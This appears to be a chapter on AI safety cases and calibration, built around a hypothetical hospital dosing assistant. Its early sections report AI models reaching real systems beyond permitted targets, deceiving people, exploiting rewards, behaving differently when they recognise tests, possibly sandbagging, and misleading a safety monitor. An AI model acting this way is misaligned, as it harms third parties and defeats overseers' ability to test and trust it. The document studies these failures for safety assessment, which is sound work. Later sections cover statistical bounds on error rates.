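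Even where the components of a safety case can be given probabilities, those probabilities have to be very high. Barrett and colleagues examined part of a safety case in which seven components all had to hold. For 95% confidence in the overall claim, they needed about 99.3% confidence in each component, because $0.993^7 \approx 0.95$. They expect that level to be very hard to reach when a component depends on a judgement about the future.

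### Mistaken beliefs about the test

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, runs cybersecurity tests in which a model has to retrieve a hidden piece of text from a simulated computer network. Its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, disclosed that three models had accessed three organisations' real systems during such tests. The test environments were connected to the internet because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, its testing partner. Both companies had believed there was no internet access, and the models were told so in their prompts. The earliest incident dated from April, but neither company noticed until July, when Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs after OpenAI disclosed that its own models had escaped from a test environment.

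Two more of Anthropic's beliefs turned out to be wrong. It had thought its review covered the runs that could have reached the internet, but the search had missed a set of transcripts. In August it found a fourth incident among them, which dated from January. Anthropic had also reported that the models mistook the real systems for part of a simulation, based on what they repeatedly wrote in their reasoning. In a September alignment assessment, it wrote that it should not have made such strong claims based only on the models' statements. When it edited the transcript of one model, Claude Mythos 5, to make it clearer that the systems were real, the model behaved much as before and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

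Until something arrived from outside, each model's context was the same whether the connection was open or closed, so its token probabilities were the same. The dosing assistant's developer could make a similar mistake by testing the assistant with last year's drug reference, thinking it was this year's. The assistant might then quote last year's doses with a confidence of 0.97, and the developer couldn't tell from that number which edition it had used.

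Inspection is the best remedy for this kind of uncertainty. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) asks testing partners to verify the network settings before every evaluation, to have the model try to escape under close supervision, and to confirm that each task can be solved. It also asks them to phrase limits as instructions ("You should not access the internet") instead of claims ("You do not have internet access"), because the instruction still applies when a misconfigured network makes the claim false. A developer can be nearly certain of a setting that someone has checked, but one that nobody thought to check belongs at level 4.

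### Unknown inputs and users

If a new ward opens and its staff start asking the assistant about premature babies, the probabilities it gives its answers to the old test questions stay the same, even if it gets many of the new questions wrong.

Anthropic's tests before release had a gap of this kind, because they had never included a cybersecurity exercise that gave mixed signs of being real and couldn't be solved within the permitted targets. After the incidents, Anthropic built a simulated one. Claude Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action, such as deceiving a person or breaking into a third party's system, in 82% of 150 runs. The newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 did so in 31% and 33% of runs. The program running the exercise tried to provoke bad behaviour, which probably raised these rates. Anthropic also doesn't know how often such situations occur in real use, so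 it can't use the rates to estimate the risk in deployment.

Experience after release can reveal inputs that nobody foresaw. METR (2026), an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed Anthropic's case that Claude Opus 4.6 posed little risk of sabotage. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe was "very low but not negligible", but found several supporting claims weak. It wrote that it would have been less confident if the model had not already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. The January incident that Anthropic found in August involved an early version of the same model. It happened in a test, so it doesn't contradict METR's statement about public use, but it shows that a lack of known incidents is reassuring only if someone has searched thoroughly.

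Developers can reduce this uncertainty by sampling real questions and narrowing the permitted uses. Burton and Herd suggest that a car could detect every obstacle if it can't reliably tell what counts as a pedestrian. Similarly, the hospital could limit the assistant to adults and a fixed list of drugs, and send all other questions to a pharmacist. If the developer can defend the sample, it can give the share of familiar kinds of question a probability at level 3, but unforeseen kinds remain at level 4.

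### Behaviour that changes when the model recognises a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested. Models that reason in writing sometimes remark that they are being tested. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception, reported that the rate of such remarks had risen from 2% to 20.6% during one experimental training run. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) cites a larger rise, from 20% to 80%, during the training of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5.

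Counting how often a model remarks that it is being tested misses any model that recognises a test without saying so. Li and colleagues therefore asked 12 models directly to tell 413 transcripts of tests from 333 of real use, choosing the questions that worked best for each model. The AUROCs ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and the newest model scored highest in each of the three commercial families. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found signs of the same ability in all six models it examined. A simple classifier could separate test prompts from deployment prompts using the models' internal activations, with an AUROC above 0.7 at the best layer.

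Models may recognise tests much less often when nobody asks, and Li and colleagues treat their figures as an upper bound on unprompted recognition. They also found that which model wrote a deployment transcript explained 11% of the variation in how test-like the transcript seemed, so differences in style can distort the measurement. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (2026), a judge flagged awareness of testing in under 5% of cases in every condition for 11 of 15 models.

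A model that recognises a test may not behave differently as a result. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) separates recognising a test, saying so and acting on that recognition. The evidence on whether models act on it is mixed. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) reports that adding or removing remarks about testing changed how often models took covert actions in the work by Apollo Research and OpenAI. It also cites a 2026 study by Knecht and colleagues in which the same kind of change had at most small effects on the answers of open-weight reasoning models.

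Some models may behave better when they think they are being tested, and others may behave worse because they conclude that nothing is at stake. In Anthropic's simulated exercise, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions only in runs where they had correctly stated that the environment was fake, so their rates of about 30% may overstate how often they would take such actions in real use. This is only weak reassurance, because Mythos 5 had also described real systems as simulated.

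Suppose the developer's test questions are neatly typed, the ward's are full of abbreviations, and the assistant checks its arithmetic only when a question looks like an exam question. It could report a confidence of 0.97 in both settings while making more mistakes on the ward. Its confidence and score on the test would still correctly describe its behaviour there.

The developer could mix test questions into real traffic, or mark a sample of the answers given on the wards. With access to the model's internals, the developer could also change its activations and see whether it behaves differently. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment in which Hua and colleagues trained a model to behave differently in tests. They then adjusted its activations and made it behave during a test as it did with real users.

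Developers can measure how well a model recognises tests and give an uncertainty interval for the result. Whether the model behaves the same way in real use as it does in tests is a level 3 question, and sometimes there isn't enough information to answer it at all. *A Calibrated Instrument* also reports that an outside evaluator declined to issue an alignment assessment because the model appeared to recognise the evaluation.

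### Abilities the test did not bring out

A safety case may claim that a model can't do something because it failed to do it in testing, but the failure may be due to how the testers asked. Li and colleagues showed GPT-5.4 transcripts from two sets of tests. The model identified at most 5% as tests when asked about the motivation behind each conversation, but more than 89% when asked where each conversation came from. A tester who had asked only about motivation would have concluded that GPT-5.4 could hardly recognise these tests. Across models, using one fixed set of questions instead of the best ones for each model lowered the AUROC by up to 0.08.

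Token probabilities describe a model's response to the prompt it received, so a confident failure on that prompt doesn't rule out success on another. The model might also be sandbagging, or underperforming on purpose. Li and colleagues assume that their models answered honestly and acknowledge that nobody has tested this assumption.

The developer of the hospital's assistant might claim that the assistant can't alter a prescription in the patient records because it never managed to during testing. To support this, the developer could try many prompts, connect better tools, train the model further on the task and invite outside testers to do the same. The best result is only a lower bound on the model's ability, and estimating how much more the model could do takes a level 3 judgement about how thorough the search was. The claim would be easier to defend if the records system blocked changes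 from the assistant.

### Wrong labels and unreliable graders

The answer key is not in the assistant's context, so correcting a mistake in the key changes the measured failure rate but not the assistant's confidence. Suppose the true failure rate is $e$, the markers miss a share $m$ of the wrong answers, and they wrongly reject a share $f$ of the right ones. The measured rate is then

$$r = e(1 - m) + (1 - e)f.$$

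In the developer's test, $r$ was 1%. If the markers never rejected a right answer but missed half of the wrong ones, 24 of the 1,200 answers were wrong and the true error rate was 2%, which fails the hospital's requirement. If they caught every wrong answer but rejected 1% of the right ones, all 1,200 could have been correct.

Markers may also make more mistakes on some kinds of question than on others. Burton and Herd warn that unconscious bias can cause this. A pharmacist who rarely treats children might miss most of the errors in children's doses, where the assistant is weakest.

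A language model used as a grader can share the mistakes of the model it grades. Anthropic tested whether one of its monitors, a Claude model that looks for reckless actions, would have caught the Mythos 5 incident. The monitor flagged only about 1% of the actions because it accepted Mythos 5's reasoning that the environment was simulated. It flagged about 50% when the reasoning was removed. But removing the reasoning doesn't always help, because in another of the incidents the monitor would probably have flagged nothing if the model hadn't written about the harm it was causing.

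Grading faults also affect training. During a freeze of about a month in spring 2026, Anthropic flagged more than 10% of its training environments, the tasks and scoring rules its models learn from. The faults included broken tasks and rewards a model could get by cheating. In some cases human reviewers dismissed correct warnings as false alarms, so flawed environments stayed in use.

To estimate $m$ and $f$, the developer can have a second group of pharmacists mark a random sample of both accepted and rejected answers without seeing the first group's marks. This gives a level 2 interval if the second marking is reliable. If both groups rely on the same outdated handbook, whether to trust either group's marks is a level 3 question.

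### Errors absorbed from training data

A model that has learned a wrong dose from most of its training documents will tend to repeat it in every sample, and its stated confidence may be high. In Ma and colleagues' tests, up to 44% of a model's unanimous answers were wrong, though some of these errors may not have come from the training data.

Outdated knowledge can also distort how a model interprets new evidence. During its incident, Mythos 5 took the 2026 date on the systems it had reached as proof that they were staged, and it may have done so because its training data ended too early for 2026 to look like the present. Anthropic treats this as an example of biased reasoning, so outdated knowledge may be only part of the explanation.

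The developer can look for such errors by testing doses that have changed since the model's training data was collected and marking the answers against current guidance. The assistant could also look up the current dose before replying, but the developer would then have to test whether it follows the source. With an independent, up-to-date answer key, the developer can calculate a level 2 interval for the share of repeated errors, but if the key may contain the same mistakes, the uncertainty is at level 3.

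### Rare triggers and altered confidence

Some faults appear only in unusual circumstances. The incidents Anthropic disclosed in July involved six of the 141,006 runs it had reviewed. A random sample of 2,000 of those runs would have had about an 8% chance of including any of the six.

People can also train a trigger into a model on purpose, as Hua and colleagues did when they made a model behave differently in tests. An attacker who could change the assistant's training data might teach it to recommend a dangerous dose, with a reported confidence of 0.99, whenever a question mentions a certain brand of drug. Its confidence on all other questions could be as well calibrated as before. If the brand appears in one question in 100,000, a test of 2,000 questions has a 2% chance of including it, and even a test that did might show only one more error.

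Ordinary training can distort a model's expressions of doubt too. In February 2026, Anthropic discarded three days of Claude Mythos Preview's training after finding signs that the model was exploiting its rewards. In one case, the model was adding excessive disclaimers and caveats to exploit a reward meant to encourage honesty, which would have misled anyone who took them as a measure of its doubt.

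The hospital can restrict who may change the training data, the weights and the software that reports the confidence, and verify that the files match those it tested each time before the assistant starts. A separate check against a maximum dose would also help, because it works whatever confidence the assistant reports. A random sample can give a level 2 limit on how often a fault occurs under the sampled conditions, but not on how often it occurs once an attacker uses a trigger saved for later. That risk needs a level 4 judgement about who has had access.

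### Changes after the test

Updating the assistant's weights, prompt or tools may change its error rate without changing the confidence it reports, because nothing ensures that the two change together.

To see how much additional training can change a model, Anthropic trained a variant of Claude Opus 4.8 on 80 environments where it could score well by cheating. Anthropic later put the variant through a simplified simulation of the attack in which OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The variant carried out the attack in 38% of runs, with a margin of error from about 26% to 52%, while the ordinary Opus 4.8 never did. Anthropic chose the faulty environments deliberately, so a routine update would probably have a smaller effect. But even retraining with the same data and a new random seed can change a model's behaviour.

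Changing the prompt can also change what a model does. When Anthropic replayed parts of another model's incident with added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often. At the hospital, someone shortening the assistant's instructions could make it less cautious by removing a line that tells it to ask for a child's weight.

Burton and Herd recommend showing that an update which improves one property doesn't unacceptably worsen another. They also mention that a change in hardware can affect performance by lowering numerical precision. The developer should record the exact version of every part, approve changes before anyone installs them, and repeat the relevant tests. A retested version can have a level 2 interval, but the effect of an update nobody has designed yet is a matter of judgement.

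### Harms that nobody has defined

The developer's test counts wrong doses. If the assistant gives the right dose but advises a nurse to crush a slow-release tablet, which can release the whole dose at once, the markers may still count the answer as correct. The assistant's confidence would also be high, because it concerns the dose.

Burton and Herd describe a "semantic gap" between what people intend a system to do and what they specify. They attribute it to the complexity of the system and its environment, and to handing decisions to a machine that lacks the understanding a person would bring. People may also disagree about how much risk is acceptable, and testing the model cannot settle that disagreement.

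Anthropic had described forms of biased reasoning in earlier models, but before it analysed the incidents, it had not tracked the behaviour closely, measured it across training runs or counted it as a failure. It then used a classifier to look for mild forms in the training of five models. The classifier flagged between 1.7% and 4.1% of episodes, depending on the model and the stage of training.

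To find missing harms, the developer could ask nurses and pharmacists how an answer with the right dose might still hurt someone, and add each new harm to the test. Barrett and colleagues expect developers to have blind spots about their own systems, so they recommend outside reviewers explicitly tasked with finding flaws in the argument. The developer can measure a harm's rate once someone has defined it, but the chance that an important harm is still missing stays at level 4.

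### A checklist for the safety case

The levels below apply before the developer has taken the steps in the last column.

| What the developer may not know | Probability or judgement? | What would reduce the uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the test was set up as intended | Judgement (level 4) until someone inspects it | Check network access, tools and reference data before each run |
| What users will ask | Probability for familiar questions (level 3), judgement for unforeseen ones (level 4) | Sample real questions, limit the permitted uses and keep reviewing after release |
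| Whether the model behaves the same outside tests | Interval for how well it recognises tests (level 2), subjective probability for the effect on behaviour (level 3) | Mix tests into real traffic and mark answers from real use |
| What the model could do with better prompts or tools | Lower bound from the best test result, judgement about the rest (level 3) | Search harder, involve outside testers and block forbidden actions in software |
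| Whether the marks are right | Interval if a reliable second marking exists (level 2), otherwise judgement (level 3) | Have independent experts re-mark accepted and rejected answers |
| Which errors the model learned from its training data | Interval if the answer key is independent (level 2), otherwise judgement (level 3) | Test facts that have changed, using current sources |
| Whether a rare trigger changes the answers or the confidence | Limit for sampled conditions (level 2), judgement for a hidden trigger (level 4) | Control access to data, weights and software, and add a separate check on doses |
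| What later updates will do | Judgement (level 4) until someone tests the new version | Record versions, approve changes and repeat the tests |
| Whether the definition of harm is complete | Judgement (level 4) | Ask users and outside reviewers, and study incident reports |

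## Measuring calibration on a finite test set

The developer of the dosing assistant has 2,000 marked answers and wants to know what they imply about the answers the wards will receive next year. Calibration studies usually summarise such a test with the expected calibration error (ECE), an average over all the answers. The hospital's requirement covers only the released answers, so the developer needs to count the errors among those and allow for chance variation.

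### Binning and the reliability diagram

A test may contain only one answer with a confidence of exactly 0.8317, and that answer is either right or wrong. To compare confidence with frequency, developers therefore group answers of similar confidence into bins. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, used bins of equal width, such as 0.8 to 0.9, and compared each bin's mean confidence with its accuracy, the share of its answers that were right. ECE is the average gap between the two, weighted by the number of answers in each bin:

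$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(B_m) - \mathrm{conf}(B_m)\bigr|,$$

where $B_m$ is the set of answers in bin $m$, $M$ is the number of bins and $n$ is the number of answers.

A reliability diagram plots accuracy against confidence, bin by bin. The points lie on the diagonal if the model is perfectly calibrated and below it if the model is overconfident. The diagram doesn't show how many answers each bin contains, so a point based on five answers looks as reliable as one based on 500.

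Binning can hide calibration errors. Suppose half the answers in a bin have a confidence of 0.81 and 91% of them are right, while the other half have a confidence of 0.89 and 79% are right. The bin's mean confidence and accuracy are both 0.85, so the gap between them is zero even though both halves are miscalibrated.

### Why small tests overstate the error

Now suppose that a model is perfectly calibrated and a bin contains 100 answers at 80% confidence. On average 80 will be right, but the number varies with a standard deviation of 4, so one test might find 84 and the next 77. Over many tests these deviations average out to zero. ECE uses their absolute values, which can't cancel, and the average absolute gap is about

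$$\sqrt{\tfrac{2}{\pi}} \times \sqrt{\tfrac{0.8 \times 0.2}{100}} = 0.80 \times 0.04 = 0.032,$$

or 3.2 percentage points. With ten such bins, the ECE of this perfect model would also average about 3.2 points. Splitting the same 1,000 answers into 40 bins would roughly double it.

In *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation* (2020), Roelofs, Cain and colleagues simulated a perfectly calibrated image classifier a million times, using 200 images and 15 bins per simulation, and the expected calibration error (ECE) was consistently large. They found that the bias is worst for perfectly calibrated models. When the true gap between confidence and accuracy is large, chance is about as likely to shrink the measured gap as to widen it, but when the true gap is zero, chance can only widen it. ECE can also be too low, because overconfident and underconfident predictions in the same bin cancel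 out.

Guo, Pleiss and colleagues suggest that high-risk applications may need the maximum calibration error, the largest gap between confidence and accuracy in any bin. In a small test, the largest gap may simply come from the bin with the fewest answers.

### Corrections and intervals

Roelofs and colleagues compared ways of estimating calibration error on simulated models whose true calibration error they had set. Estimates were less biased when bins held equal numbers of answers than when bins had equal width. The best method for perfectly calibrated models was to estimate the bias in each bin and subtract it, while the best for miscalibrated models was their own, which keeps adding bins as long as accuracy still rises from each bin to the next. They also used calibration error to choose among three ways of recalibrating each of ten image classifiers. Choosing by standard ECE gave the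 same result as choosing by a more careful reference estimate for three of the ten classifiers, and choosing by their method did so for seven.

*Verified Uncertainty Calibration* (2019) also estimates the bias using a normal approximation to the chance variation, then subtracts it. The paper describes this correction as a heuristic, and it matters most when there are many bins or few answers. The paper also notes that uncorrected estimates can be too high by different amounts for different models. One model can therefore have a lower estimated ECE than another without being better calibrated.

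*V-ECE* (2026) uses some of a model's answers to learn where the model is overconfident or underconfident, then measures the miscalibration on the rest. Chance patterns in the first set of answers don't carry over to the second, so they no longer inflate the result. But the estimate comes out too low wherever overconfidence looks like underconfidence in the first set, or the reverse, and in a safety case an underestimate is more dangerous than an overestimate.

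Even a corrected estimate needs a confidence interval. *A Confidence Interval for the $\ell_2$ Expected Calibration Error* (2024) provides one for a version of ECE that squares the gaps between confidence and accuracy, using a debiased estimate that is approximately normally distributed in large samples. Many researchers instead use the bootstrap, which resamples the test set with replacement and measures how much the result varies. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026), a reliability audit of language models, uses 1,000 resamples to compute an interval for the difference in ECE between stated confidence and token probabilities. The bootstrap measures sampling variation but doesn't remove the bias in ECE, so part of such a difference could still arise because the two ECE estimates are biased by different amounts.

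### How many answers a calibration test needs

Collecting more answers reduces the bias slowly. *Information-theoretic Generalization Analysis for Expected Calibration Error* (2024) derives an upper bound on the total bias, which arises because wide bins blur real differences in calibration and narrow bins contain too few answers. Even with the best number of bins, this bound shrinks only with the cube root of the number of answers, so halving it takes eight times as many answers, compared with four times as many to halve the margin of error on a simple failure rate.

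In *The Verification Tax*, Wang (2026) estimates that for a model that gets 16% of MMLU's 14,042 exam questions wrong, differences in ECE below about 2.8 percentage points are indistinguishable from noise, compared with 0.6 points for differences in accuracy. These figures are rough at best. Wang's formula leaves out a constant factor and gives about 2.5 points rather than 2.8 for the stated inputs, and one of the paper's test runs has an error rate of 100%. It is easier to accept the paper's more general point that a test on which a model makes hardly any errors can't show much about how often the model is wrong when it is confident.

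Showing that one model is better calibrated than another can take fewer answers if the difference is large. *Calibration without Ground Truth* (2026) compares base models with their instruction-tuned versions on sets of multiple-choice questions. It draws 1,000 random subsets of each size and looks for the smallest size at which the base model has the lower expected calibration error in at least 97.5% of the subsets. In one case, about 750 of 9,741 questions were enough.

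### Errors among the released answers

A low ECE doesn't guarantee a low error rate among released answers. In the developer's test, the 1,200 released answers had a mean confidence of 0.99 and 99% were right, so their gap is zero. Suppose the 800 answers held back for a pharmacist had a mean confidence of 0.74. Since 64% of them were right, their gap is 10 points. With these two groups as the bins,

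$$\mathrm{ECE} = 0.6 \times 0 + 0.4 \times 0.10 = 0.04.$$

A second, hypothetical assistant also releases 1,200 answers with a mean confidence of 0.99, but gets 36 of them wrong. It is perfectly calibrated on the other 800 answers, so its ECE is $0.6 \times 0.02 = 0.012$. The second assistant has the better ECE, but 3% of its released answers are wrong, which exceeds the hospital's 2% limit. The first assistant's miscalibration is all in answers that a pharmacist will check.

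The exact match between 12 errors and a confidence of 0.99 is partly luck. A perfectly calibrated assistant would make exactly 12 errors in only about 11% of such tests, and its count would differ from 12 by nearly three on average. The developer needs to know which true error rates could plausibly have led to so few errors. If the true rate is $b$ and the questions are independent, the chance of at most 12 errors is

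$$\sum_{j=0}^{12} \binom{1200}{j}\, b^{\,j} (1-b)^{1200-j}.$$

| True error rate $b$ | Chance of 12 or fewer errors in 1,200 |
|---|---|
| 1.0% | 58% |
| 1.5% | 9.0% |
| 1.6% | 5.4% |
| 1.615% | 5.0% |
| 2.0% | 0.5% |

The one-sided 95% upper confidence bound is the error rate at which the chance of seeing 12 or fewer errors in 1,200 answers is 5%, which is about 1.6%. The spreadsheet formula BETA.INV(0.95, 13, 1188) calculates it, where 13 is the number of errors plus one and 1,188 is the number of right answers. *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2017) uses the same bound and describes it as the tightest possible for a single classifier. The 95% means that if the developer repeated the whole test many times, the bound would fall below the true error rate in at most 5% of the tests.

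The developer can therefore claim that fewer than 2% of released answers will be wrong, provided the markers were right and deployment resembles the test. The same test can't show that the error rate meets a 1% requirement, because a true rate of 1.5% could easily produce 12 errors. With 1,200 released answers, the developer can claim a rate under 2% if there are at most 15 errors, and under 1% if there are at most 6.

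Doing this arithmetic before the test helps the developer choose its size. An assistant with a true error rate of 1% would meet the 2% requirement in only about 85% of tests of this size, so the developer might want a larger one. The smallest test that could support the 2% claim has 149 released answers and no errors.

Simpler formulas can give bounds that are too low. The usual normal approximation adds 1.645 standard errors to the observed rate, which gives 1.47% instead of 1.6%. When a test has no errors, both this approximation and the ordinary bootstrap give an upper bound of zero, however few answers there are. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) compares seven interval methods by simulation, checking how often each 95% interval contains the true rate. Bootstrap intervals contain it too rarely when samples are small and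 accuracy is high, and the paper examines a simple repair that adds one or two imaginary successes and the same number of imaginary failures to the data.

### From a point estimate to a cautious one

In *Can you trust your ML metrics?*, Herd and Burton (2024) argue that single figures such as "98% accurate" usually overstate what a developer can claim about safety. They trained a network to recognise traffic signs and tested it on 480 images of construction signs, which a self-driving car must not miss. It recognised 470, or 98%. They treated the true recognition rate as unknown and used the counts to form a probability distribution over it, with a reported 95% interval of 95.6% to 99.1%. They suggest that a safety case might use the lower end of that interval, 95.6%.

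The distribution the paper describes gives a 95% interval of about 96.2% to 98.9%, but the published limits match a 99% interval. Both intervals have a lower limit well below 98% because 480 images is a small sample.

Herd and Burton then reduced the estimate to reflect doubts about the model's calibration and the test data. They used subjective logic, which divides an opinion into belief, disbelief and uncertainty. One opinion can discount another, as when a person trusts a report less after learning that its source is unreliable. They discounted the recognition rate using the network's Brier score, which was good at 0.004, and the lower limit fell to 94%. They assumed several values for how well the test images covered real driving conditions, rather than measuring it. At 99% coverage the lower limit was 91%, and at 90% coverage it was 70%.

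The allowance for sample size is ordinary statistics, but the discounts are harder to defend. The count already includes the ten signs the network missed, however well calibrated its confidence was, yet the calibration discount widens the interval about as much as discarding more than half the images would. The coverage discount addresses a real gap in the evidence, but no theorem links 90% coverage to a lower limit of 70%. Herd and Burton call the work preliminary and say further studies need to check whether the discounted distributions capture the actual statistical uncertainty.

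### What invalidates the bound

The 1.6% bound is valid because the developer set the 0.95 threshold before the test. If the developer had tried many thresholds on the 2,000 answers and kept the one with the best result, that result would partly reflect luck, which the formula doesn't account for. The same problem occurs if the developer tests several checkpoints on the same questions and reports only the best, or keeps adjusting the prompt until the assistant passes.

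A stricter threshold isn't always safer. *Stability-Compensated Threshold Calibration for Selection-Conditioned Risk Control in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the error rate among accepted answers need not fall as the threshold rises. If the assistant is highly confident in a few wrong doses, raising the threshold might cut the released answers from 1,200 to 600 but the errors only from 12 to 10, which would increase the error rate from 1% to 1.7%.

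Related questions can also make the upper bound too low. Suppose the 1,200 released answers came from 300 distinct questions, each worded in four ways, and the assistant got three of those questions wrong in all four wordings, making 12 errors. This is equivalent to 3 errors in 300 independent questions. The observed rate is still 1%, but the upper bound rises to 2.6% and the assistant fails the requirement. Real questions are rarely this closely related, but those about one patient or copied from one ward's protocol may well share errors. The developer could keep one question from each group, or use an interval method that treats the group as the unit of sampling.

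Small groups of answers give weak bounds. If only 25 of the released answers concerned children and all were right, the 95% upper bound on the error rate for children would still be 11%. A claim about children therefore needs more test questions about them. If the developer computes separate 95% bounds for ten wards, the chance that at least one is too low can be far more than 5%, so each bound needs a smaller error probability.

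### Choosing a threshold with the test data

The simplest safe way to set a threshold is to choose it using one set of marked answers and compute the bound from a fresh set, but this takes more marking time. *Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2021) shows how to use the same answers for both. For each candidate threshold, the method tests the hypothesis that the error rate is above the limit, and answers are released only at thresholds where the test rejects that hypothesis.

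One version, fixed-sequence testing, works as follows:

1. Before looking at the results, the developer sets the limit (2%), the acceptable chance of a false claim (5%) and an ordered list of thresholds, starting with the one most likely to pass.
2. At the first threshold, the developer counts the released answers and the errors among them, then computes the chance of so few errors if the true rate were exactly 2%. This is the p-value.
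3. If the p-value is at most 0.05, the threshold passes and the developer moves to the next one.
4. At the first failure, the developer stops. Any threshold that has passed is safe to use, and the lowest usually releases the most answers.

Suppose the developer had listed four thresholds for the dosing assistant. The figures for the 0.95 threshold come from the original test, and those for the other three are invented to go with them.

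| Threshold | Released | Wrong | Observed error rate | p-value | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 700 | 5 | 0.7% | 0.005 | Pass |
| 0.97 | 1,000 | 8 | 0.8% | 0.002 | Pass |
| 0.95 | 1,200 | 12 | 1.0% | 0.005 | Pass |
| 0.93 | 1,300 | 18 | 1.4% | 0.063 | Fail, so stop |

The developer can use 0.95. The observed error rate at 0.93 is also below 2%, but a true rate of 2% would produce 18 or fewer errors in about 6% of tests, which is slightly too often to rule out that rate.

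The developer can run several tests at the 5% level without lowering that level, but only if it fixes the order of the thresholds in advance and stops at the first failure. It can then approve an unsafe threshold only if the first threshold on the list with a true error rate above 2% passes, and the chance of that is at most 5%. Without a natural order, the developer can use the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% by the number of thresholds. With 20 candidates, each p-value would have to be at most 0.0025, and the 0.95 threshold would fail.

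Geifman and El-Yaniv's earlier method, selection with guaranteed risk, finds a confidence threshold by binary search, so it needs no list of thresholds. It ranks the answers by confidence, then lowers the threshold when the upper bound on the error rate is below the limit and raises it otherwise. To allow for the search, it divides the permitted chance of exceeding the limit by the number of steps. On a set of small photographs, with a limit of 1% and a permitted chance of 0.1% of exceeding it, the method accepted 79% of the test images, and the error rate among them was 0.92%.

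For the dosing assistant, a search over 2,000 answers takes 11 steps, so each bound has an error probability of $0.05/11$, or about 0.0045. With 12 errors in 1,200 answers, the upper bound is 2.02%, and the assistant narrowly misses the requirement. The answers and the threshold are the same as before, but choosing the threshold by search raises the bound enough to eliminate the earlier margin.

*When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?* (2026) applies a similar method to language models. It uses marked examples to set a confidence threshold for claims in long texts, with a guarantee that holds with a chosen probability. The model replaces a claim that falls below the threshold with a vaguer one instead of withholding it. An assistant unsure of an exact dose might similarly give the usual range, but a nurse would still need the exact dose from someone else.

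The type of guarantee matters as much as the threshold. *LEC* (2025) tests a method on eight language models and reports that the error rate among accepted answers stayed below the target when averaged over 500 random splits of the data. In one comparison, the method kept 9.5% more acceptable answers than one based on upper confidence bounds. But the error rate can average below 2% and still exceed 2% on many individual splits. The hospital will run one test and deploy one threshold, so it needs a method that limits the chance that this threshold is unsafe.

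## Checking calibration when deployment differs from the test

The 1.6% bound on the dosing assistant's error rate applies only if next year's questions resemble the test questions. But the hospital could open a new ward, or a regulator could change a recommended dose. Any such difference in inputs or conditions between the test and deployment is called a distribution shift. It can raise the error rate without changing the assistant's reported confidence.

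### Three kinds of shift

Let $x$ be a question and $y$ its correct answer. Researchers classify shifts by which part of the joint distribution $p(x, y)$ changes.

Covariate shift is a change in the mix of inputs, $p(x)$, while the relation between question and correct answer, $p(y \mid x)$, stays the same. Suppose 1% of the assistant's released answers about adults are wrong and 7% of its released answers about children are wrong, and its mean confidence is 0.99 for both groups. If 2.5% of the answers concern children, the overall error rate is 1.15%. If 20% concern children, the error rate rises to 2.2%, but the mean confidence is still 0.99.

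Label shift is a change in how often each answer is the correct one, $p(y)$, while the distribution of questions that go with each answer, $p(x \mid y)$, stays the same. Suppose nurses ask an assistant whether prescriptions are safe. 90% of safe prescriptions and 10% of unsafe ones look routine, and the assistant calls every routine-looking prescription safe. If 10% of all prescriptions are unsafe, 1.2% of its "safe" answers are wrong, so a confidence of 0.988 is well calibrated. If inexperienced prescribers raise the unsafe share to 30%, 4.5% of its "safe" answers are wrong. The assistant can't tell from a routine-looking prescription that the unsafe share has risen, so its confidence stays at 0.988.

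Conditional shift is a change in $p(y \mid x)$. When new guidance halves the dose of a drug, an answer that was right last month becomes wrong, and the assistant repeats it with the same confidence. Models seem to contain some information about which facts go out of date. In *Detecting Outdated Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026), a simple classifier applied to the internal activations of six models detected facts that had changed since training, with AUROCs of 0.83 to 0.95. Even with such a classifier, a nurse would need another source for the new dose.

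A conditional shift can leave overall accuracy unchanged. *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) gives an extreme case in which a model assigns a confidence of 0.25 to half its answers and 0.75 to the rest. In the first setting, 25% of the low-confidence answers and 75% of the high-confidence answers are right. In the second, the two rates are swapped. Accuracy is 50% in both settings and the confidences are identical, but in the second every confidence is wrong by 50 percentage points.

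### The dosing assistant on the children's wards

Only 30 of the 1,200 released answers in the developer's test concerned children, and all 30 were right. The hospital now plans to use the assistant on its children's wards, and it expects 20% of released answers to come from those wards.

If the error rate within each group stays the same in deployment, the developer can compute an upper bound on each group's error rate and average the bounds, weighted by each group's share of deployment. With two groups, allowing each bound a 2.5% chance of being wrong keeps the chance that either is wrong to at most 5%.

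| Group | Released in test | Wrong | 97.5% upper bound | Share in deployment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adults | 1,170 | 12 | 1.78% | 80% |
| Children | 30 | 0 | 11.6% | 20% |

The combined bound is

$$0.8 \times 1.78\% + 0.2 \times 11.6\% = 3.7\%.$$

The test therefore no longer supports a claim that under 2% of released answers will be wrong. The assistant may still meet the requirement, but 30 answers are too few to show it. If it got 7% of the children's doses wrong, it would have an 11% chance of answering 30 such questions without a mistake.

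Part of the rise from 1.6% to 3.7% comes from bounding the groups separately, which allows for bad luck in both at once. This method would give a bound of 2.03% even with the original mix of patients. But a less cautious method would not support the claim either. Even if the developer knew that the adult error rate was exactly 1%, the usual 95% bound for the children would be 9.5% and the combined bound would be 2.7%.

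The assistant's confidence on any given question has not changed, but the developer is now making a claim about a different set of questions and has less evidence about some of them.

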